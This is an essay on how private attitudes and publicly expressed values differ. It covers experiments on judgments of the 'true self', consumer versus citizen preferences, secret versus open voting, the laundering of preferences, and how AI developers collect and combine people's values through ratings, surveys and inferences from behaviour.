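Most of the examples that people use to argue about private attitudes and public commitments favor an attitude or commitment that readers already approve of. Most readers today find Pasternak's private pleasure at the Nobel Prize and the gay man's private attraction admirable or innocent. They also approve of the public commitments in the promotion rule and in the statements of Sunstein's ashamed racist. Readers may find each verdict obvious because they like the attitude or commitment it favors.

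One remedy is to reverse the morals of an example and see whether the verdict still holds. A manager might work at a firm where everyone thinks loyalty requires promoting friends and relatives. He sincerely upholds this norm but occasionally feels drawn to strangers who do better work. He considers this feeling cold and wishes he could be rid of it. Anyone who says the original manager values fairness because he endorses it on reflection should say this one values favoritism for the same reason. Some endorsement theorists will accept that. Those who can't accept it need a further reason for their first verdict.

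### Whether "value" is a moral word

The argument's second premise is open to challenge. Knobe and Roedder concluded that the ordinary concept of valuing is partly moral. On their view, whether a person values something depends on his beliefs, desires and feelings of guilt, but also on whether the thing is good. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, compares the role of the thing's goodness to a tie-breaker, since people can agree that a committed Nazi values vile things. "Generous" is similar, because calling someone generous both describes and approves of him. If "values" is such a word, the liberals and conservatives were not making a mistake about Mark, because their different answers expressed their disagreement about homosexuality.

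This would also explain why telling people that John was evil deep down barely changed their views of what he valued, since this did not make discrimination any better. But the result is too uncertain to give the explanation much support.

If the reply is right, ordinary speakers aren't confused, but that doesn't make their verdicts better evidence of what Mark cares about. Someone who wants to know that, perhaps to decide how to treat him, would have to separate what a speaker reports about Mark from what the speaker thinks of homosexuality. If the word mixes the two, it would be better to ask narrower questions, such as what Mark regrets and what he would give up.

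Antti Kauppinen thinks that the word can be purely descriptive and that the asymmetry comes from how people interpret one another. If a friend says that Jonathan thinks George W. Bush is doing a great job, a listener who disagrees with Jonathan supposes first that he has his facts wrong, then that he has questionable values, and only as a last resort that he is irrational. Kauppinen's paper discusses an early draft in which Jim was called George, and he thinks participants interpreted George in the same way, filling in the story to make him as decent and coherent as the evidence allowed.

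He also thinks this is usually a good bet. Normal people tend to know that kicking a man on the ground is wrong, and someone who has dealt with people of other races face to face, in a setting that didn't dehumanize them, has probably recognized that they matter. The racist Jim may therefore value equality more than he realizes. This guess is reasonable because it relies on moral knowledge that nearly everyone shares. That shared knowledge doesn't help with Mark, since equally charitable liberals and conservatives can fill in his story in opposite ways, and they can't both be right.

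The Uehiro Centre's article suggests that people shouldn't choose between Pierpont's faith and his desires, because both define who he is, just as a shy person may also long for company. On this view, the moral argument should be about which side he ought to be faithful to. This separates facts about Pierpont from advice to him, and it is probably right about his identity. But it does not settle what he values, because something such as an exhausted parent's temper can be part of a person without being one of her values.

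### What participants did not have to judge

These experiments compare beliefs with feelings, not what people say in public with what they keep private. The stories about Jim don't mention whether he has told anyone what he believes or hidden what he feels. Mark upholds his belief publicly by leading a seminar, but he also openly admits his feelings, so participants had no secret to weigh against his public stance. All the beliefs are also sincere, so no character resembles Havel's greengrocer, who displays a slogan he doesn't believe.

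Participants also couldn't separate conviction from conformity, because each Jim shares the outlook of the people around him. Lee and Feldman came closer to separating the two by asking how well each change fitted social norms. People were slightly more likely to attribute a change to the true self when they thought it fitted, with most correlations between 0.07 and 0.30. This is some evidence against the idea that people regard conformity as superficial, though people often also approve of changes that fit social norms. The forced choice was also biased, because it defined the surface self as what a person has learned from society or other people. Anyone who thought that kindness was both learned and genuine had to pick one self or answer "none of the above".

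A better test would keep the attitude and its moral content the same and vary only where the person expressed it. Some participants might read that the manager stated the promotion rule at a meeting, and others that he wrote it in a diary or on an anonymous form. The researchers could then add a penalty for disagreeing and repeat the test with a norm participants disapproved of.

Even that would only measure what people think about the manager, because an invented character has no values beyond those in the story. To find out whether such judgments are accurate, researchers would have to ask people about someone they know and compare the answers with what that person later defends, regrets or gives up.

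## Which to count in votes and public decisions

Even if researchers could reliably tell what everyone valued, a government deciding whether to build a road through a forest would still have to choose which values to act on. A person can sincerely want something that no public decision should give her. She can also give two answers to what looks like one question, and knowing that both are sincere doesn't help the government choose between them.

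### The ski resort at Mineral King

In *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), a chapter of his book *The Economy of the Earth*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes how his environmental ethics students read about a legal dispute over Mineral King, a valley in the middle of Sequoia National Park. The U.S. Forest Service had decided to lease the valley to Walt Disney Enterprises for a ski resort. Disney planned a $35 million complex of motels, restaurants and swimming pools for 14,000 visitors a day, and California proposed a 20-mile highway to reach it. Sagoff asked how many students had visited the valley, or would visit while it remained undeveloped. About six raised their hands. Others complained of the mosquitoes and the lack of movies.

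According to the philosopher Russell Keat's *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994), many of the students told Sagoff enthusiastically that they would visit the resort, but nearly all said the government should not allow it. They found the plan loathsome and thought the nation's values required the country to keep the little wilderness it had left.

A planner would build the resort if he counted what the students would do as visitors, but not if he counted what they favored as citizens. Both answers can be sincere, because someone can want to ski in a valley and still think that nobody should build a ski resort there. The students also gave both answers aloud in the same classroom, so the difference came from the question rather than the audience. A course on environmental ethics may have encouraged them to sound indignant, and anonymous written answers would have been a useful check.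 But they had just admitted how much they would enjoy the resort, so they can't have been very anxious to impress.

### Preferences and judgments

Sagoff attributes the two answers to two roles that almost everyone has. As a consumer, a person pursues her own interests, and her preferences only indicate what she wants. As a citizen, she judges what is right for the whole community, and other people can ask for her reasons and tell her she is mistaken.

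Sagoff complains that environmental economists treat both people's wants as consumers and their convictions as citizens as preferences. In a cost-benefit analysis, they may ask people how much they would pay to keep a river clean, then add up the answers. Many people refuse to name a sum, or say that no amount would be enough. Economists tend to see this as a fault in the survey or in the respondents, but Sagoff thinks the question is absurd. He compares it to reaching a verdict by asking jurors, before they have heard any evidence, which verdict they would prefer and how strongly.

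Economists reply that they can count such concerns. In the 1960s John Krutilla introduced the idea of existence value, the value people place on something even if they never use it. According to Resources' *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, this idea has changed how Congress and the courts view environmental protection. The students' objection to the resort could therefore go into the same calculation as their wish to ski. Their preferences may not even have conflicted. A student might most like the valley to stay as it is, but prefer visiting the resort to staying away if Disney builds it, and that single ranking would explain both of the answers she gave in class.

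In a 1993 essay, Sagoff argued that economists face a dilemma over concerns such as a woman's wish to save whales for the whales' sake. The total they calculate is supposed to measure people's welfare, and her concern isn't about her own welfare, so it doesn't belong in the total. But if economists leave it out, they ignore the terms in which people usually argue about public policy. He accused them of avoiding the choice by treating the money she would pay to save whales as the price of a warm feeling. Cookson (1996), in *Welfare Economic Dogmas*, replied that none of Sagoff's criticisms of environmental economics is fatal and that many misunderstand the theory.

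An economist could escape the dilemma by saying that the total measures only what people want, whether or not it benefits them. Governments would then need another reason to follow it, and the choice between adding up what people would pay and holding a vote can decide the result. Suppose that 1,000 skiers would each pay $100 for the resort, and 3,000 other people would each pay $20 to prevent it. The skiers' total is $100,000 and their opponents' is $60,000, so the calculation favors building. A vote would go three to one against it. Everyone could be sincere in both procedures, but the calculation gives more influence to people who are willing and able to pay more.

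Keat agrees with much of Sagoff's criticism but rejects his division between the two roles. He points out that someone may value a clean river for what it adds to her own life, such as its beauty. Treating this as a preference isn't a mistake, though she may reasonably refuse to put a price on it, as she would with a friendship. Sagoff's complaint applies only if she also claims that polluting the river is wrong.

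More importantly, Keat argues that consumption is a shared value too. Many Americans believe a good society gives everyone ample opportunity to enjoy what money can buy, and they support the schools and markets that make this possible. He suggests changing the experiment by asking the students to consider other people's interest in the resort as well as their own. They would then have to weigh wilderness against consumption as citizens. They might still reject the resort, but choosing it for the sake of other skiers would be no more selfish than protecting the valley.

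Keat's reply is persuasive. A planner can't assume that people who favor protecting nature are answering as citizens and that everyone who favors skiing is only expressing a personal want. Citizens might even decide, after a debate, to leave such matters to cost-benefit analysis. That would still be a political decision, though Keat thinks it would be a bad one.

### Bentham and Mill on the ballot

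A ballot paper doesn't record whether a person voted as a consumer or as a citizen. In nineteenth-century Britain, reformers disagreed about whether secret voting would encourage people to vote in the wrong role.

In *Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and the Secret Ballot*, Theuns (2017) distinguishes two arguments for secrecy. One is that it protects voters from intimidation, for example by a landlord who could evict them. The other, which he associates with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, is that if an election is meant to combine what voters want, their votes have to reveal it, and people who vote in front of others may falsify their preferences.

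Bentham favored secret ballots in mass elections but open voting in legislative assemblies. Adrian Vermeule's *Open-Secret Voting* (2010) describes an exception Bentham made for assemblies suspected of being under hidden influence. They could vote openly and then secretly, and the secret vote would be an appeal "from the apparent to the real wish of the assembly". Bentham's example was a Polish council that Russia had bribed or intimidated. A proposal that an army should have leaders independent of the council lost the open vote by 148 to 114, then won the secret vote by 140 to 122.

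John Stuart Mill once supported the secret ballot but came to oppose it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argues that a vote gives a person power over others, which nobody has a moral right to hold for his own benefit. The voter therefore holds it in trust for the public and, like a juror, must decide by his honest opinion of what is right, not by his personal wishes. If the vote belonged to him as his house does, nobody could blame him for selling it. Because the public has an interest in how he votes, he should normally vote in public.

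Mill gives the example of a law about married women's property at a time when only men could vote, and asks whether a man's wife and daughters aren't entitled to know how he voted. The Chartists, a working-class movement for political reform, had similarly objected to secret voting while most workers had no vote.

Mill thought that many voters would have "two sets of preferences", one on private grounds and one on public grounds, and that they would be willing to admit only to the public ones. He saw this reluctance as a reason to make them vote in public, whereas Bentham would have seen it as a reason to doubt what they said in public. Mill's claim was that only the public preferences should decide how other people are governed, and it didn't depend on those preferences being more truly the voter's own.

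Mill also argued that publicity does more than make people conform. Someone who expects blame for his vote needs firm reasons for it, so being watched can strengthen a dissenter. Mill recognized that this doesn't apply to a voter at the mercy of a powerful person, who would answer to that person instead of the public. He thought secrecy was justified in the late Roman republic, where the rich were growing more tyrannical and the poor more dependent, and in Athens, where gangs of wealthy young men might threaten voters. He also accepted it in private clubs, since members may choose their company freely. But he believed that landlords and employers in England were losing their hold over voters, and that voters' own selfishness had become the greater danger. Parliament disagreed and introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

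### What one vote is worth

Bentham and Mill both expected people voting in secret to follow their private preferences. In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that in a large electorate, even a secret vote can't be relied on to show which result the voter wants. They distinguish two ideals of voting. On the preference ideal, a vote should show which result the voter wants, all things considered. On the judgment ideal, it should show which result the voter thinks is best for everyone.

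Suppose Helen would be 10,000 better off if candidate A beat candidate B, because A would cut her taxes. She has already decided to vote, and she has one chance in a million of deciding the election. She also likes to think of herself as someone who cares about the poor, whom B has promised to help. Voting for B would give her a pleasure worth 0.50 to her.

| | Value of the chance to decide the result | Pleasure in the act of voting | Total |
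|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote for A** | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Vote for B** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, her expected gain from voting for A is only 0.01, compared with the 0.50 she gets from the pleasure of voting for B. She therefore votes for B, although she would choose A if the decision were hers alone. A's victory would have to be worth more than 500,000 to her, rather than 10,000, for her to vote for A. If a million people in her position reasoned as she does, B would win, and each would have given up 10,000 for a pleasure worth 0.50.

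Brennan and Pettit's own example is more favorable to the preference ideal. A middle-class American choosing between George Bush and Michael Dukakis in 1988 has one chance in 12,000 of deciding the election and would gain $12,000 if Bush won. Voting for Bush therefore has an expected value of one dollar to him. If his friends admire people who care about the poor, he may think it worth more than a dollar to be able to tell them truthfully that he voted for Dukakis.

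Secrecy doesn't remove such motives. A voter may want to be on the winning side, show solidarity with his class or annoy a group he dislikes, and he can act on any of these motives alone in a booth. Helen's vote expresses something she cares about, perhaps even one of her values, but it doesn't show which candidate she wants to win. The same problem arises whenever we infer preferences from choices that have almost no effect on the result.

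The argument is weaker when voters care about other people. Suppose instead that a victory for A would cost Helen 10,000 in tax but make a million strangers 1,000 better off each. If she values a stranger's gain a thousandth as much as her own, the strangers' gains are together worth 1,000,000 to her, and a one-in-a-million chance of securing them is worth 1. Subtracting 0.01 for the same chance of paying the tax makes voting for A worth 0.99 to her, which is more than the pleasure of voting for B.

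Brennan and Pettit anticipate this objection and reply that even altruists care about what their altruism costs them. But Helen's chance of causing the cost is just as small as her chance of causing the benefit, so the reply works only if voters care extremely little about strangers. If they care slightly more than that, a secret vote in a close election may be better evidence of what they think good for the country than of what they want for themselves. This fits research by Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet, cited by Brennan and Pettit, which found that American voters punished the governing party for a bad national economy but not for their own financial troubles. But in a district where one party always wins by a wide margin, the chance of deciding the result is so small that Helen's pleasure would prevail again.

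Brennan and Pettit conclude that institutions should aim at the judgment ideal. They think voters would be more likely to meet it if others could see how they voted, because they would want to be able to defend their votes, and self-interest is a poor defense to a neighbor whom the same policy will harm. Under their proposal, several voters would enter the polling station at once and go to one booth to vote for A or another to vote for B. Nobody would record how each person voted, but voters couldn't be sure of keeping their choices secret.

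A voter might respond by voting as his friends do. Brennan and Pettit answer that most people in a diverse society have friends with different opinions, who would notice if someone tailored his vote to please them. That is less true of someone who lives, works and worships with the same fifty people than of a professor with colleagues from several countries. Brennan and Pettit admit in a footnote that social pressure may be undesirable in closed communities. They also accept secrecy as a second best wherever intimidation can't be eliminated, as in Northern Ireland at the time.

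### Who would be watching

In *Open Voting in General Elections*, Manin argues that publicity does not make voters answer to the public as a whole. Even if anyone could look up any vote, nobody would read millions of records. People would look up those they know, so each voter would answer to his family, neighbors and colleagues, and Manin sees no reason to think they are less selfish or malicious than the voter. Brennan and Pettit want no records, but this objection applies to their proposal too, because the people most likely to see Helen walk to a booth are her neighbors.

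Bernard Manin also points out that candidates would have the strongest reason to find out how people voted. A candidate who pays for a secret vote can't check that he received it, but open voting would let him reward supporters and punish opponents. Brennan and Pettit say that no politician could afford to buy enough votes in a large electorate. Manin replies that politicians have countless ways to reward and punish people, such as ordering a tax audit, and that laws against bribery are hard to enforce. He adds that rich people could more easily use their resources to influence people whose votes they could see. Mill feared that secrecy would turn the vote into private property, but Manin thinks only a public vote can be used effectively for private gain.

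Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, objects to open voting even where nobody would bribe or threaten a voter. She thinks the right to vote doesn't entitle people to use it however they like. Similarly, a person can have a right to speak and still do wrong by inciting a crime. Voters may therefore have a duty to consider others without having to prove to their neighbors that they have done so.

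Annabelle Lever argues that Mill was wrong to treat voters like legislators. Legislators make binding decisions for people who can't take part in them, and have to answer to those people. Ordinary voters have very little power, and most of the people they supposedly hold it in trust for can vote too. Conscientious people also disagree about what the public good requires, and some reasonably put other duties first, such as stopping a massacre abroad. If voters had to justify their votes to anyone who asked, shy and inarticulate people might stay away from the polls, while confident and privileged people would do well.

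Lever observes that Brennan and Pettit use the tiny effect of one vote against the preference ideal but never consider what it means for the judgment ideal. They can answer her about motives, because a voter under their scheme would care what her neighbors thought even though her vote hardly affected the result. But Lever's stronger point is that one badly considered vote harms almost nobody, so preventing one can't justify exposing a voter to public humiliation.

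Her distinction between voters and legislators gives the best answer. Citizens should be able to vote in secret because they need protection and have little power, while legislators should normally vote in public because the people they govern need to know what they have done. This holds whether or not people are more truly themselves in secret. Even if a legislator's public vote is less authentic than the one he would cast alone, his constituents are entitled to see the vote that counts.

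### Voting twice

Bentham's idea of holding both an open and a secret vote seems to avoid the choice. Vermeule describes several bodies whose results changed when they started or stopped voting in public.

| | In the open | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Italian Parliament, 1986, confidence in Bettino Craxi's government** | Won by more than 100 votes | Lost |
| **Universal Postal Union, 1964, excluding South Africa over apartheid** | 58 for, 30 against, 26 abstaining | 56 for, 58 against, 3 abstaining |
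| **Alaska judicial council, one candidate for judge** | All seven members spoke in favor | Lost 4–3 |

Vermeule argues that a difference between open and secret results doesn't show which one is true. Mill could say that the open votes expressed the members' judgments and the secret ones their selfishness. The Postal Union figures also can't be explained simply by people pretending to agree, because support for excluding South Africa was only 2 votes lower in the secret vote, while opposition was 28 higher and abstentions were 23 lower. Most of the difference probably came from delegates who had abstained in public to hide their opposition, although the totals don't show how any individual delegate voted.

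Secrecy doesn't reliably make voters more honest. After a scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union made its judges' marks anonymous, partly to stop them favoring skaters from their own countries. The advantage of having a judge from one's own country grew, probably because the public could no longer catch biased judges. Openness can also backfire. When the U.S. Congress began publishing which members had obtained money for local projects, spending on them rose, partly because members saw what others were getting and asked for more.

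Vermeule also finds a flaw in Bentham's reasoning. If the secret vote shows what an assembly really wants, the open vote is useless. It adds nothing when the results match, and everyone should ignore it when they differ. Knowing this, members might use the open vote to posture.

Vermeule would have a group vote once in public and once in secret, and treat the results as two opinions from the same people. He hopes that members will vote more responsibly in public and more independently in secret. If a panel of scientists advising a government agency approves a drug both ways, the agency can be more confident. If the results differ, it learns that members' judgments depend on whether the vote is public, and it can ask why. The procedure works best when members share an aim and lack information, and when their vote is only advice. It is much less useful for a general election, because voters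 have different aims and officials would have to announce beforehand which result counted, so they would still have to choose between open and secret voting.

### Removing preferences before counting

Open voting is supposed to keep voters from acting on their worst motives. In his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", the political theorist Robert Goodin defended a more direct approach, in which public decision-makers may exclude some preferences before adding up the rest.

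Suppose a town is deciding whether to open a hostel for refugees. Thirty refugees would each gain 10 units from it. Two hundred residents would each lose 2, only because they dislike foreigners and would hate to know that the refugees were comfortable. If the town counts everything, it refuses, because the loss of 400 outweighs the gain of 300, but it opens the hostel if it leaves out the hostility. The residents' dislike may be deep, lasting and fully endorsed, so every theory of valuing might agree that it reflects their values. The town can accept this and still leave their hostility out of its decision.

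The obvious objection is that whoever launders preferences imposes his own values. Many officials in the past would have excluded a gay couple's wish to live together as perverse, and they would have felt as sure as the town does about the residents' hostility. In the experiments on true selves, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which of the same man's attitudes were really his, so an official who believes he is only removing distortions may be removing whatever he disapproves of.

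One response is to let people launder their own preferences. Goodin observed that people often have several preferences on a matter and may express only the more respectable ones in a public decision. Mill relied on this tendency, as did Elster in his account of hypocrisy in public debate. But this approach wouldn't help refugees in a town where everyone boasts of hating foreigners.

Another response is to exclude only the preferences a person disowns. If the manager says in a survey about whom to promote that he is ashamed of preferring people from his old school, the firm can ignore that preference without overriding his values. This is the least intrusive kind of laundering, but it doesn't exclude the residents' hostility, because they are proud of it.

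Refusing to launder preferences isn't neutral either. Keat points out that economists who simply add up preferences rely on the ethical theory that the right policy is the one that satisfies people's preferences most. The town would be acting on that theory if it let the residents' hostility keep the refugees out. Since any method of counting imposes some value, the objection is strongest against people who launder in secret or change their rules to suit the case. If the manager's firm announces beforehand that it will ignore remarks about a candidate's school, managers who disagree can argue against the rule, which they can't do if someone in personnel quietly deletes the remarks.

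## Which values AI systems collect and combine

Developers who train an AI system on people's ratings, clicks or instructions have to decide which of a person's words and actions express that person's values before they can combine them with anyone else's. They rarely know what to leave out as clearly as a firm that has promised to ignore remarks about a candidate's school.

### One person with two sets of goals

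Some people who think about advanced AI have hoped that a powerful system could infer a person's preferences from how their mind works, make those preferences consistent, and act on them. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Dai, 2009) describes a hypothetical agent for testing such proposals. The agent has an unconscious part that wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part that controls what the agent says and does. The unconscious part can't act directly, but it can give the conscious part pleasure and pain, and change which things the conscious part wants for their own sake.

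Suppose the unconscious part makes the agent love number theory because mathematicians gain status. The agent will sincerely say that it studies numbers for their own sake. One day the unconscious part finds a better route to status in politics and philanthropy. The agent then takes these up and decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time, which feels to it like a sudden insight. Dai thought the model explained several human habits, such as honestly wanting power for altruistic reasons and then dropping the altruism once that power is secure.

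Dai saw three ways to extract this agent's preferences:

- Treat the agent as one individual. It then wants health, sex, status and power, and its love of mathematics is only a means to them.
- Count only what the conscious part wants.
- Treat the two parts as separate individuals and look for a compromise between them.

Dai had doubts about all of these options. Treating the agent as one individual reduces the conscious part to a tool, even though that part is in charge from day to day and may be the only one that matters morally. It could even build an altruistic AI before the unconscious part took its altruism away. But if only the conscious part counts, the result depends on the day someone examines the agent, which seemed wrong to Dai. He associated the compromise with Robin Hanson and said he wasn't sure he understood the case for it.

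One reader defended the element of chance, arguing that people often fall in love more or less by accident and don't love the person any less when they think about it. Another asked what the conscious part would want if someone told it about the unconscious part. Dai replied that he didn't know. The question still seems the right one to ask, and it is close to Colburn's test for influences that have to stay hidden. If the agent learned why it had taken up number theory and still loved the subject, there would be good reason to count the love as its own, but much less reason if it felt used and gave up mathematics.

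People may not resemble this agent. One reader doubted that mathematics brings enough status to explain why so many talented people pursue it, and thought such enthusiasms come from a general tendency to take up whatever other people encourage. *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander, 2010) extended the model, and a commenter objected that a person has one mind, with both conscious and unconscious activity, and that an inner conflict doesn't turn it into two. Alexander answered that he hadn't seen a better model of such conflicts. Even if the commenter is right and the manager has no second mind with its own aims, anyone who wants to act on the manager's preferences still faces Dai's choice about what to do with his pull toward people like himself.

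### What behavior can't settle

A program might infer what people want from what they do, without a theory of the mind. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it can't work without further assumptions, because people make mistakes and their actions alone don't show which ones are mistakes.

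Suppose a program has watched the manager long enough to predict all his choices. He picks the best candidate when he can't see the names on the files, but an old schoolmate when he can. Each row of this table gives an explanation that fits all his choices.

| What he values | How well he pursues it |
|---|---|
| **Promoting the best candidate** | Well, except that a familiar name sways him |
| **Promoting people from his old school** | Well, except that he falls back on merit when he can't tell who they are |
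| **Exactly what he does in each situation** | Perfectly |
| **The opposite of what he does in each situation** | As badly as possible |
| **Nothing** | He would act this way whatever he valued |

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits if *p*(*R*) equals the behavior the program has observed. Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever reward function it receives. The program can therefore attribute any values to the person. Watching longer won't help, since the program can already predict the person perfectly.

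A program that looked for the simplest explanation of the manager's behavior would tend to choose one of the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior itself. The last three rows of the table come very close to that minimum, because a line or two of code can build each of them from the record of what the manager did. The rows that a human observer would take seriously also have to specify how a familiar name sways him, or when he falls back on merit.

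Even a sensible explanation of someone's behavior has an alternative that is almost as simple. If the planner −*p* treats any reward function the way *p* would treat its negative, then (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same behavior as (*p*, *R*). The manager who loves fairness and usually achieves it can't be distinguished by his behavior from a manager who hates fairness and reliably does the reverse of what he wants.

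The result about simplicity is not fully proven, because a program's length depends on the computer language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this wouldn't happen in any reasonable language. They also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an ignorant assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible shortfall. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how large the shortfall is likely to be.

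They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. But liberals and conservatives disagreed about Mark, so a developer who relies on these shared assumptions will find them least helpful where people's moral views differ.

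If the program asks the manager what he values, it still needs an assumption about how his answers relate to his values, because answering is also behavior. Similarly, the cynic had an explanation for the repentant drunk's remorse as well as his drinking.

### A hundred people and one rule

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether an AI assistant should refuse to write jokes that demean a group of people. In a meeting where everyone can hear, 75 say yes. On a private form, only 45 say yes, all of whom had also said yes in the meeting. So 30 people gave different answers in public and in private. An interviewer discusses the question with them in confidence, and 20 decide to stand by their public answer.

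| | People | In the meeting | On the form | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always for refusing** | 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Stand by their public answer** | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Stand by their private answer** | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| **Always against refusing** | 25 | No | No | No |
| **Total for refusing** | | **75** | **45** | **65** |

If the developer follows the majority, the assistant refuses to write the jokes when he counts the answers from the meeting or on reflection, and writes them when he counts the forms. If he requires two-thirds, the assistant refuses only when he counts the answers from the meeting, because the 65 on reflection falls just short.

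The figure of 65 is based on the assumption that the other 70 people would keep their answers after a similar conversation. If 15 of the 45 consistent supporters changed their minds, support after reflection would drop to 50, which is not a majority. A developer who interviews only the people who contradicted themselves will miss such changes.

Two separate polls wouldn't even identify those people. The totals would still be 75 and 45 if 35 people said yes both times, 40 said yes only in the meeting and 10 said yes only on the form. To find out who changed their answer, the developer has to link each form to a name, so the form can be confidential at best, not anonymous. Someone who feared exposure might well give the same answer on it as in the meeting.

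The 20 who stand by their public answer needn't have lied on the form. Some may laugh at such jokes and have answered as people who would like to hear them, as Sagoff's students did when they thought about skiing. The jokes may demean 5 of the 100 people, and their complaint doesn't depend on whether the total is 65 or 45. Even a perfect count would therefore leave open whether the developer should follow it.

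### What developers actually collect

Expressed values are those people state where others can see and attribute them. Elicited private values are those people reveal when questioned anonymously or confidentially. Developers use several methods that tend to collect one or the other, and some that collect neither.

| Method | What people provide | What the developer mostly gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid ratings** | Choices between two answers, under a company's instructions | The preferences of a particular workforce at work |
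| **Usage and engagement data** | Clicks, time spent, return visits | Revealed preferences, including habits and compulsions |
| **Anonymous surveys** | Answers that nobody can trace | Elicited private values |
| **Public consultations** | Statements and votes that others can see | Expressed values |
| **AI-mediated deliberation** | Opinions, and reactions to drafts of a joint statement | What a group's members will accept as a common position |
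| **Interviews about past choices** | What they paid attention to in choosing | Values they endorse on reflection |

The best-known example of AI-mediated deliberation is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model drafts statements from the written opinions of a small group, the members rank and criticize them, and the model revises them. The members may accept a statement that none of them would have written, so on Gilbert's account the statement could be the group's view without being any member's own.

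Paid ratings have long been the standard source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores. A common formula for the score, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If 75 percent prefer the refusal to the joke, the refusal's score is higher by ln(75/25), or about 1.10. With 65 percent its lead is 0.62, and with 45 percent it trails by 0.20. Training then pushes the assistant toward the answer with the higher score. It learns to refuse from the meeting and to joke from the forms, and neither source teaches it that people disagree.

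Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, try to preserve the disagreement by sorting people into groups and learning a separate set of priorities for each. They measure how well each group's priorities represent its members' choices and how much the groups differ. In the example of the jokes, a single set of priorities matches 65 of the 100 people on reflection, while two sets match everyone. A third would only duplicate one of the others. The researchers tested the method on people's choices of train journeys, where each group could have its own recommendation. An assistant could likewise tell such jokes to some users and refuse others, but this wouldn't satisfy people who think it shouldn't tell them to anyone.

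### Words against choices

People may describe their preferences poorly even when they have nothing to hide. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more from what people write or from what they choose. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analyzed results from 267 of them.

In an experiment by Ellis and Huang, each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. Later, each participant made 13 similar choices themselves. Ellis and Huang set up two agents with Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time, and gave one the participant's first 13 choices and the other the instructions. Participants could earn a bonus from lotteries that the agents chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

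The agent that saw a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74 percent of the later ones, and the agent that read the person's written instructions predicted 71 percent. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent with no information about the person got 65 percent right. An agent that saw only two well-chosen earlier choices did as well as the one that read the instructions. The instructions people wrote seem to have lowered accuracy, because an agent reached 73 percent when it followed instructions that the model had written from a person's 13 choices.

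The agent that read people's instructions did worst for those whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice. Someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the bigger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. This is inconsistent with the theory because both probabilities have been divided by four. With each additional reversal of this kind, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent that read the instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent that saw the choices. The two agents did about equally well for people who made no such reversals. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to describe.

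Most participants chose to rely on the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But among those for whom one agent actually did better, only 56 percent chose it, which is statistically no better than guessing.

These results concern the difficulty of putting preferences into words, not social pressure. Liking a risky lottery isn't embarrassing, and Ellis and Huang leave cases in which people want to look good to future research. Their measure scores an agent on how well it predicts what the person later chooses, so if someone writes down a principle and then fails to live up to it, the instructions count as wrong. If the manager told an agent to promote on merit and then picked his schoolfellow, an agent that had learned his bias would score higher than one that followed his instructions. This seems harmless for lotteries, but for promotions it would assume that the manager's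 choice represents his values better than his stated principle does, which is the question at issue.

Ellis and Huang also gave agents both written instructions and a record, and looked at cases where the two conflicted. The Claude agent followed the instructions in 67 percent of these cases, and an agent built on GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent. Ellis and Huang think the companies' different training methods may explain the difference. A person who gives both agents the same instructions and record may therefore find that one follows his instructions more often than the other, though neither company asked him which the agent should follow.

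### What people ask for and what they pick

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who had each written a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. The researchers assigned the answers to categories of values and found that 49 percent asked for truthfulness. Friendliness and care came next at 23 percent, then usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each.

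The respondents who valued truth didn't all mean the same thing by it. Some wanted facts from experts, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. Respondents openly disagreed on other matters. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent didn't. Of the 11 percent who mentioned limits on what a model will say, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent opposed them.

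One respondent wanted to rehearse coming out and resented a model's refusal to play a transphobic parent. A rule against demeaning speech can thus work against the people it is meant to protect. Many others attached conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it. Neither a choice between two answers nor a yes-or-no vote on demeaning jokes lets people state such conditions.

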